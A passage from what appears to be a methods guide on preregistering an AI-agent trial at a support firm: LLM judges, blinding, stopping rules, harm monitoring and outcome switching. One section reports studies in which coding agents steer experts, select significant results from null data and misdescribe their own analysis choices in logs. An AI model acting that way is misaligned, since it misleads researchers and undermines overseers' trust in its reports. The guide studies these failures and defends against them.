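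A researcher who wants a particular answer can usually get it by choosing which model and prompt to label the data with. When human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. When human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible in 70% of cases.

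Honest researchers also ran a high risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. With GPT-4o, the best model tested, the labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where there was none, and missed or reversed 36% of the real differences. The average of these two error rates is 31%, and for the smallest models it was about 50%. Errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05. High agreement between human labellers did not predict which tasks a model could label safely, so the support firm can't use its graders' alpha to justify replacing them with a model.

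Newer models may do better than these, and the human labels are themselves an imperfect guide to the truth.

### Registering for the next model

Naming the judge and prompt in the plan helps only if the firm hasn't already tried them on the trial's tickets. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to rule this out, which is to use a judge that doesn't exist yet:

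1. Develop the prompt, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them all, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a developer releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can name developers and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It should also specify how many unusable outputs disqualify a model and what to do if that happens.

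Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of the two days had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. They tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

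Of the manipulations that succeeded on one model, 17 of 23 (74%) failed on the next model for the reviews, and 32 of 44 (73%) failed for the diaries. The researchers also registered their own test on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. That is encouraging, but with only seven cases the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

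The thresholds were also low. In the diary task, a conventional significance test would have required 59%, and only two of the 44 manipulations reached that. About a quarter of all usable combinations of model and configuration passed the 53% threshold. If success on one model did not predict success on the next, about three-quarters of the manipulations would fail to transfer, as happened. The method therefore seems to remove the advantage of having searched, but to leave the error rate of an honest researcher who picks one configuration.

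Switching to a different grader model can't remove a bias that all models share. If the grading prompt rewards long answers and the agent writes them, the new model may well reward them too.

The drawbacks are small. In the period studied, a researcher would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model, and real effects were detected about as often as when the researchers reran the same model. Delaying the study alone would not have given the same protection, because four of the six models released after registration could still be manipulated by at least one configuration.

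The support firm should change its rule to require a grading model released after the last ticket closes. Under the current rule, an eligible model might appear in the second week of the trial, leaving ten weeks in which someone could test prompts on it. The rule should also exclude models from the agent's own family.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

The firm can correct for an LLM judge's errors as it would for a human grader's, but it needs a human-graded random sample from each arm. Suppose the judge passes 74% of tickets in the agent arm and 70% in the other. People then grade 200 random tickets from each arm and find that the judge's pass rate was 6 percentage points too high in the agent arm and 2 points too high in the other. The corrected rate is 68% in both arms, so the 4-point difference disappears. If the firm had pooled the two samples, it would have subtracted 4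 points from each arm and kept the false difference.

The human sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of tickets, the margin of error on the corrected effect is about ±7.5 points, before allowing for the grouping of tickets into teams. The 400 human marks alone would give about ±9 points, so the judge's thousands of extra marks add little precision. Reaching ±2.5 points would take about 1,800 human-graded tickets per arm.

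Baumann and colleagues found that mixing human and LLM labels without a correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. The best correction brought this down to about the intended 5%, but the corrections also increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no LLM gave false positives about 10% of the time. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the lowest overall error rate of any method. If a firm can afford to have people grade a sample large enough for its main result, it should rely on their grades for that result and use the LLM judge for secondary questions.

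### Blinding in practice

The person who prepares the tickets should remove names, signatures, system tags and reply times, since an agent that answers in four seconds is easy to recognise. Each grader should get tickets from both arms in random order. If one person graded all the agent's tickets and another graded the rest, a difference in strictness would look like an effect of the agent.

Style is harder to hide. In their follow-up, Chae and colleagues had a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite all the research proposals in a common style before the judges saw them. The support firm could do the same with its replies, but a rewrite may correct a mistake or introduce one. It is safer to give human graders the original wording and use rewritten replies only as a check on the LLM judge, after someone has compared a sample with the originals. For outcomes such as politeness, the firm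 shouldn't rewrite anything, because style is part of what it is measuring.

To check whether the blinding worked, the firm can ask graders, only after they finish marking, to guess which arm each ticket came from. Asking earlier could prompt them to look for clues. About 50% of guesses will be right by chance, so with 400 guesses, more than 55% right suggests that graders can recognise some of the tickets. If 70% are right, graders recognise about 40% of the tickets and guess the rest (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70).

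Correctly guessing which answers came from the agent doesn't prove that graders' marks are biased, because if the agent really gives better answers, graders may guess correctly just by assigning the good answers to it. The firm should therefore ask graders what they based their guesses on. It has a reason to distrust the marks if they recognized the agent by something other than the quality of its answers, such as always ending with a bulleted list.

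### Who should grade

Vendors have reasonable arguments for grading in-house. They have the full logs, which may be the only way to tell whether the agent issued a refund or just promised one. They may already have permission to handle the customers' data, whereas an outside grader would need a new contract. They also know the product well enough to spot subtle mistakes.

Even if these arguments hold, the vendor doesn't have to assign the grades that decide the result. A program can check refunds against the payment system. Outside graders can work on the firm's own computers, with personal details removed. The vendor's experts can comment on the rubric before the trial, when nobody knows which arm a strict or lenient rule will favour.

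People at the firm that bought the agent also have a stake in the result. A manager who chose it will want it to succeed, and staff who fear for their jobs may want it to fail.

| Who grades | Main weakness | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, with its own LLM judge | All three kinds of dependence | Outsiders regrade a random sample from each arm |
| The vendor's staff, blinded | They have a stake and may recognise the agent's style | The same, plus a guessing test |
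| The buyer's staff, blinded | They may want the agent to succeed or fail | Graders from a department that doesn't use it |
| Outsiders whom the vendor pays | They may hope for more work | A fixed fee, paid through a third party |
| Outsiders whom a third party chooses and pays | They cost more and don't know the firm's policies | Practice on old tickets |

For most firms, blinded staff from another department are a good compromise. If the vendor insists on grading, it should submit all its marks before a third party draws the sample that outsiders will regrade. Otherwise, the vendor could take more care with the tickets it knows others will check.

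### The plan's entry on grader independence

For the support firm:

- **Who grades.** The four graders work in our training department and do not manage or support any of the 40 teams. The vendor does not pay them, and their pay does not depend on the result.
- **Vendor's role.** The vendor commented on the rubric before we filed this plan. We attach its comments and the changes we made. It sees no marks until we publish.
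- **Blinding.** The data office removes names, signatures, system tags and reply times. Every grader gets tickets from both arms in random order. We do not rewrite replies for human graders.
- **Guessing test.** After all marking is finished, each grader guesses the arm of 100 tickets and gives a reason. We publish the share of correct guesses and the reasons.
- **Errors in each arm.** The 300 tickets that the policy specialists mark include 150 from each arm. We report the graders' error rates separately for each arm, with margins of error.
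- **LLM judge.** The data office uses the first eligible model released after 21 June, when the last ticket closes. Eligible models are general-purpose models from the three developers listed in the attachment, which do not include the developer of the agent's model. The prompt, settings and pass mark are attached.
- **Unusable outputs.** The data office reruns an unusable output once, then leaves it out and reports how many it left out in each arm. If more than 5% remain unusable, it moves to the next eligible model and reports both attempts.
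- **Judge's marks.** We report these exploratory marks as given, and again after correcting each arm with the human marks.

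## Fixing the analysis and the rule for stopping

Even with 4,000 fair marks, an analyst at the support firm could reach different answers depending on whether they weight teams or tickets equally, adjust for past performance, or drop a week when the agent was down. A manager could also end the trial when the results happen to look good. The plan should fix the analysis choices and the rule for stopping before anyone sees results by arm.

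### Leaving the analyst nothing to choose

The clearest way to state the main comparison is as a formula. The support firm's could be

Y = a + τA + b(X − X̄) + error,

with one row of data per team. Y is the share of the team's graded tickets that staff resolved correctly during the trial, X is the same share before the trial, and X̄ is the average of X. A is 1 for teams with the agent and 0 for the others, so τ is the agent's effect. Using one row per team allows for the grouping of tickets. With 40 teams and three coefficients to estimate, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.03 standard errors, or about ±4 percentage points.

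Exclusions should depend only on facts that the arm can't have influenced, such as a ticket's language or arrival time. A rule that drops tickets closed within ten seconds as accidental clicks may suit human staff, but it would discard many real answers from an agent that answers in four seconds. The plan also needs rules for unusual events. For example, if the firm disbands a team in week 7, the analysis could keep the team and use the tickets it had already handled.

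Written rules still leave some choices open. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 published figures on immigration and support for the welfare state. Both agents succeeded when given the original code. When given only a description of the methods, each exactly matched about 1% of the figures or fewer, although Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%. Many of the errors came from choices that the original paper didn't mention, such as how to treat people who hadn't stated their income.

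The firm should therefore register the code as well as the description, after running it on data that can't reveal the result. Invented data will show whether the code runs. Last year's tickets are better, because they contain real differences between teams and real gaps in the records. The firm can assign the 40 teams to two pretend arms and make two checks:

- Shuffle the arms 1,000 times and run the code each time. About 5% of the results should be significant. A figure outside roughly 3.6% to 6.4% suggests a fault.
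- Change one in five wrong answers in the pretend agent arm to right. This raises its success rate from 70% to 76%, so over many shuffles the code should report an average effect of about 6 points.

The second check matters because faulty code often runs without an error message. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents removed almost all "loud" failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it returns a wrong number.

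Researchers sometimes test their analysis code on the trial's own data with the arm labels shuffled. Testing on tickets from before the trial is safer, because shuffling doesn't hide the trial's overall success rate, which can reveal the effect, as it can on a dashboard.

### Exploring one part of the data and testing on the other

If researchers split a sample and explore one part before registering a test on the other, the p-value from the second part has its usual meaning no matter how many analyses they tried on the first.

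Setting teams aside for exploration reduces the statistical power of the test. With all 40 teams and the adjustment for past performance, the support firm has about an 85% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. If it explores 20 teams and tests on the other 20, the chance falls to about 56%. If it explores only ten and tests on the other 30, the chance is 74%, but ten teams provide little evidence about what is worth testing.

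The firm can't avoid this drawback by splitting each team's tickets instead. If several strong teams happen to land in the agent arm, they will make the agent look good in both halves. Without the adjustment for past performance, a useless agent that shows a significant gain in the first half of the tickets would show one again in the second half about 19% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the halves were independent.

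Splitting therefore suits a vendor with hundreds of clients or a study of logs from thousands of users. The support firm should explore its old tickets before the trial and keep all 40 teams for the test.

### When a coding agent does the analysis

Many analysts now leave these choices to a coding agent. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

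An Anthropic trial tested how much such an agent can sway an expert. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the estimation of causes and effects from data) work with Claude Code for about an hour. Their task was to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme. Along the way they made four choices, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

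- measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- adjust for differences in levels between farms, or compare changes over time;
- assess all member farms or only those in the programme;
- weight farms equally or by production.

For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option. The participants, who didn't know this, went with the agent on 86% of the four analytical choices, when chance alone would give 50%. The researchers had registered four tests:

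| What the agent's lean might affect | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

People chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it didn't, so the 72-point difference is another way of stating the 86%.

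The two non-significant tests don't rule out that the agent influenced the recommendations. With 50 people, an estimate of 17 points (p = 0.069) is compatible with no effect and also with an effect of about 35 points. In an exploratory analysis, the way the agent leaned on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have shaped the conclusion mainly through the analysis.

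The trial is limited because the agent was told to argue for one side and the participants were new to farming data. The researchers also registered the plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*. But agents favor some choices even without being told to. Cornelißen also reports that an agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

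A pre-analysis plan normally fixes all four of those analytical choices, so an agent that joins afterwards has much less to influence. A written account after the fact cannot replace the plan, because it may not disclose the agent's influence. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

### Biased instructions and selected results

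Alizadeh and colleagues also had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When the prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration view, they changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions did not shift overall. When the instructions to both agents were to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, though the estimates barely changed. Claude Code had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion.

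An agent won't necessarily stick to its own plan, either. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it ran 53 on average and exceeded the plan in every run.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which agents' estimates had moved towards the political view each agent was assigned. Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates still moved that way, but those of the newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did not.

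The agents resisted a political view but still picked out significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues invented data for a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and GPT-6 Luna 98%. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data.

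Their remedy, selective replay, uses the fact that a researcher can restart an agent with no memory of what it did before:

1. Give the agent the data and a fixed prompt. It chooses an analysis and reports a p-value, p.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the chosen analysis on each. Sort them into a favourable group, where the p-value is no larger than p, and an unfavourable group.
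3. Restart the agent on subsamples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

If the agent chooses it equally often in both groups, the results did not drive the choice and p can stand. Otherwise, let f be the share of restarts that choose it in the favourable group and g the share in the unfavourable one. The corrected p-value is

pf / (pf + (1 − p)g).

In one test, GPT-6 Luna had to write a brief on immigration and welfare for a think tank, and it reported a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (f = 0.158) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (g = 0.064). The corrected p-value is about 0.03, so the result was weaker than reported but still significant. In its log, the agent described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but then wrote that it had picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate".

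The correction cut GPT-6 Luna's false positive rate on the invented data from 98% to 5.1%, but it also missed more real effects. When the programme did raise employment by 6.2 points, a test fixed in advance found the effect 79% of the time, while selective replay found it only 49% of the time.

Replay is therefore useful when nobody planned the analysis, but a plan is better. It also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results, and that the agent selects in much the same way on smaller samples. The last assumption is doubtful for a trial of 40 teams, because Gunsilius and colleagues used a tenth of the data in their simulations, which would be four teams here.

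The support firm can avoid most of these difficulties by using a coding agent only before registration, to write the code and test it on old tickets. The data office then runs the frozen code once, without the agent. If the firm also wants an agent to analyse the trial data, the plan should name the model version, because Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5 behaved so differently, and include the full instructions and the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. The firm should publish every run, including abandoned ones, since it could otherwise run the agent 20 times and report only the best result. It should also publish the complete logs, as an agent's summary may leave out how it chose its analysis.

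### Why dashboards invite early stopping

With a live dashboard, a manager can check the p-value at any time and end the trial once it falls below 0.05. Each look gives a useless agent another chance to appear effective. If the agent has no effect, five equally spaced looks produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time, and ten looks about 19%. Five independent tests would do so 23% of the time; the rate for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier data.

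At the support firm, looking at the data five times would give a false-positive rate between 12% and 13%. Lasting differences between teams affect every look, so the results are more alike from one look to the next than they would be if every ticket were independent.

Early stopping also exaggerates real effects, as small trials do. After a fifth of the tickets, the estimate's standard error is about 3.5 points, so a firm that stops then because the gain is statistically significant will report an effect of about 7 points or more, even if the true effect is 4.

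### Limits that allow for several looks

Group-sequential methods divide the 5% risk of a false positive among a fixed number of planned looks at the data. Pocock's method uses the same p-value threshold at each look, about 0.03 if there are two. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a very strict threshold early on, so the final threshold stays close to 0.05.

Suppose the support firm wants one look after half the graded tickets and another at the end. The standard error is about 2.5 points halfway and 2.0 at the end. The firm would therefore have about two-thirds of its final information at the halfway look, and O'Brien–Fleming limits would require a p-value below about 0.012 then and 0.046 at the end. In percentage points, the options are approximately:

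| Rule | Gain needed halfway | Gain needed at the end | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis at the end | – | 3.9 | 5% |
| Two looks, each at the 5% level | 4.8 | 3.9 | 8% |
| Pocock | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5% |
| Always-valid interval | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5% at most, for any number of looks |

With only 40 teams, the exact limits would be slightly higher.

An always-valid confidence interval is wide enough to have at least a 95% chance of containing the true effect at every moment of the trial at once. The firm can look daily and stop whenever it likes. One common version extends on either side of the estimate by

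√( V × (1 + V/w²) × [2 ln(1/0.05) + ln(1 + w²/V)] ),

where V is the square of the standard error and w is a number the firm fixes in advance, which determines when the interval is narrowest. With V = 2.0² = 4 and w = 6 points, this is

√(4 × 1.11 × (5.99 + 2.30)) = 6.1 points.

The ordinary interval is only ±3.9 points. For an agent that really adds 6 points, the chance of a significant result falls from about 85% to roughly 50%.

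A website that tests a sales agent on thousands of visitors a day can accept this, and it gains a lot from being able to stop early. The support firm can't, and even a single early look would save it little time. The first six weeks of tickets run until 25 April, customers then have 14 days to come back, and grading takes perhaps another week, which would leave only about three weeks of the trial. The firm should therefore analyse the benefits once, at the end.

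### Stopping for harm

Someone has to check for harm before the final analysis. In medical trials, this is the job of a data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians who have no stake in the result. They see outcomes by arm while the trial is running, but the people conducting it do not. The committee follows a charter, written beforehand, that specifies when it meets and what would lead it to recommend stopping. The sponsor or the trial's leaders then decide whether to accept its advice.

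The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the 1980s is a well-known example. Doctors were already giving two of the drugs it tested to heart patients because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. The researchers stopped testing those two drugs early, on the monitoring board's advice, because more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

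A support trial needs only a small committee, perhaps a statistician, someone who has run customer support elsewhere and a consumer-protection lawyer. None should work for the vendor or take part in the main analysis. Every two weeks, the data office gives them the number of incidents in the graded sample for each arm. Managers and the vendor don't see these figures.

As a simple guide, the committee should review the trial if the first five incidents all come from the agent arm. If incidents were equally likely in both arms, this would happen with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Repeated checks will raise some false alarms, but that matters less here than in a test of benefits, because a needless review does little harm. The committee should also check whether the five incidents have one cause, such as a wrong page in the manual, which the firm could correct without ending the trial.

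Some incidents are too serious to leave the agent running until a comparison is made. If the agent sends one customer's address to another customer, the two safety monitors who read its transcripts should be able to switch it off at once. The committee then decides whether to restart it. Tickets that arrive during the pause still count in the agent arm, since interruptions are part of what a buyer gets. The firm's managers may also have to switch the agent off for legal reasons, but they should record why, because otherwise they could cite safety as an excuse to end a trial that was going badly.

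If the trial ends early, the firm should report when it ended, who decided to end it, what they had seen, and how many tickets the firm had planned to grade. It should analyse all 40 teams as assigned, up to the date of the halt, and give the confidence interval. If the trial stops because of harm, there may be too little data to measure the benefit, and the firm should state this in its report.

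A firm that stops a study early because the results show a benefit should warn readers that its estimate is probably too high. Under the O'Brien–Fleming limits above, an agent that really adds 4 points has about a 19% chance of passing the halfway limit. When it does, the estimate averages about 7.5 points.

### The plan's entry on the analysis and stopping

For the support firm:

- **Main analysis.** The formula above, with one row per team and all 40 teams as assigned. We report τ with a 95% confidence interval.
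- **Conclusion.** We say that the agent raised correct resolutions only if the whole interval is above zero. We compare the interval with the 6-point threshold whatever the result.
- **Exclusions.** Duplicate tickets and automated spam, which the data office removes without seeing the arm or the reply. We exclude nothing on the basis of how staff or the agent handled it.
- **Disbanded teams.** We keep the team and use the tickets it handled before the firm disbanded it.
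- **Code.** Attached, with its hash. In 1,000 shuffles of last year's tickets, 5.3% of results were significant. When we added a 6-point effect, the average estimate was 6.0.
- **Coding agent.** An agent helped to write the code before registration. We attach its version, our instructions and the logs of all 14 runs. The data office runs the frozen code once, without an agent. We label any later analysis by an agent as exploratory, and publish every run.
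- **Looks at the benefits.** None before the last ticket closes and grading is complete. We will not end the trial early because the agent is doing well or badly on correct resolutions.
- **Monitoring committee.** Three people, named in the attached charter, who do not work for us or the vendor. They see incidents by arm every two weeks. They review the trial if the first five incidents all come from one arm, or at any time they choose.
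- **Who can halt the agent.** Either safety monitor, at once. Only the committee can restart it or end the trial for harm. If managers switch it off for legal reasons, they tell the committee the same day.
- **If the trial ends early.** We publish the date, the reason, the committee's written advice and the results up to that date.

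## Detecting and disclosing changes to the plan

Few trials go exactly as planned, and researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome partway through. Readers can allow for a change if they know about it. When researchers change their registered outcomes without saying so, they are outcome switching. It takes six main forms, all of which could easily happen at the support firm:

| Form | In the plan | In the published report |
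|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Customer ratings are a secondary outcome | No mention of ratings |
| Added | Nothing about sales | "Customers in the agent arm spent 8% more" |
| Promoted | Handling time is a secondary outcome | Handling time is the main result |
| Demoted | Correct resolution is the primary outcome | Correct resolution is one of ten measures in an appendix |
| Redefined | Tickets correctly resolved | Tickets closed without escalation |
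| New time window | The customer does not return within 14 days | The customer does not return within 3 days |

The redefined outcome sounds much like the original, but an agent could score 100% on it by never passing a ticket to a person, however many answers it got wrong. The shorter window would miss failures that take longer to appear. If the agent promises a refund and doesn't issue it, the customer may not notice for ten days.

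### What COMPare found

The best-known audit of outcome switching, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare, with reasons, any change made after the trial began.

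For each trial, the team took the planned outcomes from a protocol written before the trial started. If no such protocol was public, they used the registry entry from that time. At least three people checked each trial, and the check took one to seven hours. If the authors had declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The trial reports omitted 386 planned outcomes (19 of 97 primary and 367 of 818 secondary) and added 365 without saying that they were new. Five more outcomes appeared under the wrong rank, for a total of 756 discrepancies. Some accounts give lower numbers because Goldacre quoted running totals of 301 unreported and 357 added outcomes in an early interview, Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response*.

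The 87% includes trials that left out a single minor measure. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) had at least one primary outcome that was not reported anywhere. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits, in which the median share of trials with a primary-outcome discrepancy was 31%. That figure isn't directly comparable with COMPare's 19%, because it also covers primary outcomes that researchers added, demoted or measured at a different time. COMPare did not test whether the switches made treatments look better, but eight of the earlier audits looked at the effect on significance and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

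### How editors and researchers responded

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all seven they received online. Only one trial, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

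In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from the researchers who had run the trials. These were the main objections in the two papers, with the team's answers:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong (*Annals* editors) | Researchers may change them, but must declare it |
| There is no space to report every outcome (NEJM, *JAMA*, one research team) | Authors found space for an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial |
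| Registry entries are vague or outdated, so the protocol is what counts (*Annals* editors) | None of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial |
| Readers can compare the documents themselves (NEJM) | This takes one to seven hours per trial |
| The main conclusions are unaffected (*Annals* editors, some researchers) | CONSORT makes no such exception, and tolerating harmless switches makes harmful ones easier |
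| We fixed the outcomes before unblinding the data (one research team) | Authors must declare any change made after the trial began |
| One measure taken at several times is one outcome (one research team) | Effects vary over time, so authors could pick the most flattering date |

The researchers who fixed their outcomes before unblinding have the strongest defense, because it is hard to choose an outcome for its favorable result without knowing who received which drug. But readers can credit them for this only if the paper reports the change and its date. The objection about time points is also partly valid as a criticism of the totals. By COMPare's rule, a single *BMJ* trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly had 21 added outcomes, so the figure of 365 partly reflects how the team counted.

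Goldacre and colleagues were judging criticisms of their own work, but they published their coding of every outcome, and they found only two mistakes through their critics' feedback. NEJM's editors told journalists that they had found six errors in the coding of one trial. According to the team, none of the six was an error, and in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

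Only eight of the 58 research teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, although most of the others had no published letter to answer. Three teams thought their mistake was failing to update the registry entry to match the paper, but updating it would have hidden the switch.

### Economics and psychology

Economists are not required to list departures from the plan in their papers, so readers have to find them by comparing the paper with the plan, as Brodeur and colleagues did. The "populated" plan that Banerjee and colleagues recommend would reveal dropped outcomes, but it is voluntary.

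Psychologists have developed better forms for reporting deviations, but they don't follow their plans any more closely. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) cites a check of 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. Twenty-five departed from their plans, and nine of those disclosed none of their deviations. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 studies that recorded the brain's electrical activity fully followed their plans. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes a check of 459 psychology studies, which found that more than half of the articles added or omitted hypotheses.

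Willroth and Atherton propose that every paper include a standard table of deviations. Cambridge University Press's *Pre-Registration Reporting Table* has a similar purpose, and authors also use it to state whether they registered any studies that they don't report. A vendor with trials at several clients should have to state this too.

Editors seem to mind a deviation less when the authors disclose it than when a reviewer discovers it, though researchers may fear that admitting to one will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked psychology editors how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 if the authors disclosed it and 1.3 if a reviewer discovered it. Only 34 of the 170 editors they contacted are in the results, and these may be the ones who care most about openness, but the gap is large.

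### When a change is justified

Willroth and Atherton consider a deviation justifiable if it is strictly necessary or clearly improves the research. Otherwise, the researchers should keep the planned analysis as the main one and report the alternative beside it. If the support firm's system loses all the customer ratings for April, the firm has to change its analysis of ratings. It has no comparable reason to switch from a two-sided test to a one-sided one, which would turn a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04.

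Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, suggests judging a deviation by its effect on the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Switching to a better measure of correct resolution makes the conclusion more valid, but the test becomes less severe if the firm chose that measure because it gave a more favorable result.

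Rubin (2025) objects that when researchers change the plan because of the data, the false-positive rate rises by an unknown amount, even if the change makes the conclusion more valid. For example, suppose the agent has no effect, and the firm switches to a better measure only when the registered one gives no significant result. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.5, the firm will find a significant effect in about 9% of trials instead of 5%. In a real study, readers can't calculate this figure because they don't know what the firm would have done if the results had been different.

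The objection is convincing for changes made after the results are known. It is much weaker if the people deciding on the change haven't seen results by arm, because they can't tell which measure looks better by chance.

### When the primary outcome turns out to be badly measured

Suppose that on 20 April, five weeks into the trial, a telephone supervisor mentions that customers keep calling about tickets the system shows as resolved. The ticket system records only written requests, so it misses customers who follow up by phone. The data office checks 200 early tickets, drawn from all 40 teams, for which the system shows no further contact from the customer. For 18 of them (9%), the customer had called about the same problem within 14 days.

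The firm can't ignore this. Customers who are unhappy with an AI agent may be more likely to phone in order to reach a person, in which case the registered measure would flatter the agent. An acceptable response would be as follows:

1. The data office tells the study team about the 9%, but not how it divides between the arms. It also withholds the overall resolution rate, which could reveal the agent's effect.
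2. On 27 April, before anyone on the study team has seen results by arm, the team files a dated amendment. Customers who phone about the same problem within 14 days now count as having returned. The amendment explains what prompted the change and who had seen which data, and the original plan stays public.
3. The amended measure becomes the primary outcome. The firm reports the registered one beside it, with the same analysis.

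Reporting both measures can also reveal whether the agent changed how many customers phoned. If the gain is 6 percentage points by the registered measure and 3 by the amended one, the agent must have caused more customers to phone.

In the unacceptable case, the results come in first, and the registered measure shows a gain of 1 point. A manager then hears about the phone calls, declares the measure unreliable, and announces that "tickets closed without escalation" rose by 9 points. The manager's criticism is correct, but the manager would have had little reason to look for faults if the registered measure had shown a gain of 7 points. The new measure also doesn't fix the fault, since that would require counting the phone calls the firm missed.

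If the firm discovers the fault only after seeing the results, it should still report the registered outcome as the primary one, explain what is wrong with it, and present the corrected version as exploratory. If the fault is so serious that the registered outcome is meaningless, the firm should conclude that the trial did not answer its question, though a corrected measure can still justify a second trial.

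### A model table of deviations

Willroth and Atherton's table gives the original wording, what the researchers did instead, the reason, the timing and the likely effect on readers' interpretation. The support firm's version could look like this:

| The plan | What we did | Why | When, and what we knew | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket system determines whether the customer came back | We also counted customers who phoned | The system misses phone calls | 27 April. Nobody on the study team had seen results by arm | The gain is 1.1 points smaller than by the registered measure. We report both |
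| A second grader marks 10 tickets per team | The second grader marked 8 | One grader left the firm | 30 June, during grading. The data office had not released the list of arms | The margin of error for alpha rises from about 0.08 to 0.09 |
| The data office runs the frozen code once | It ran a corrected version as well | The code wrongly dropped 14 tickets as duplicates | 20 July, after we had seen the results | The gain rises by 0.2 points. We publish both versions and both results |

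The firm already knew the results when it corrected the code, so this change deserves the closest look even though it had little effect. Publishing both versions of the code lets readers check whether the error was real.

Willroth and Atherton also recommend a separate list of decisions that the plan left open. The support firm's plan, for example, has no rule for counting a customer who writes twice about one problem before anyone replies. Researchers should record such decisions as they make them, since they may not remember the dates and reasons months later.

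### Checking papers against plans automatically

Peer reviewers often don't look at a study's registration. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues have built a free tool, also called RegCheck, to make it faster to compare a paper with its registration.

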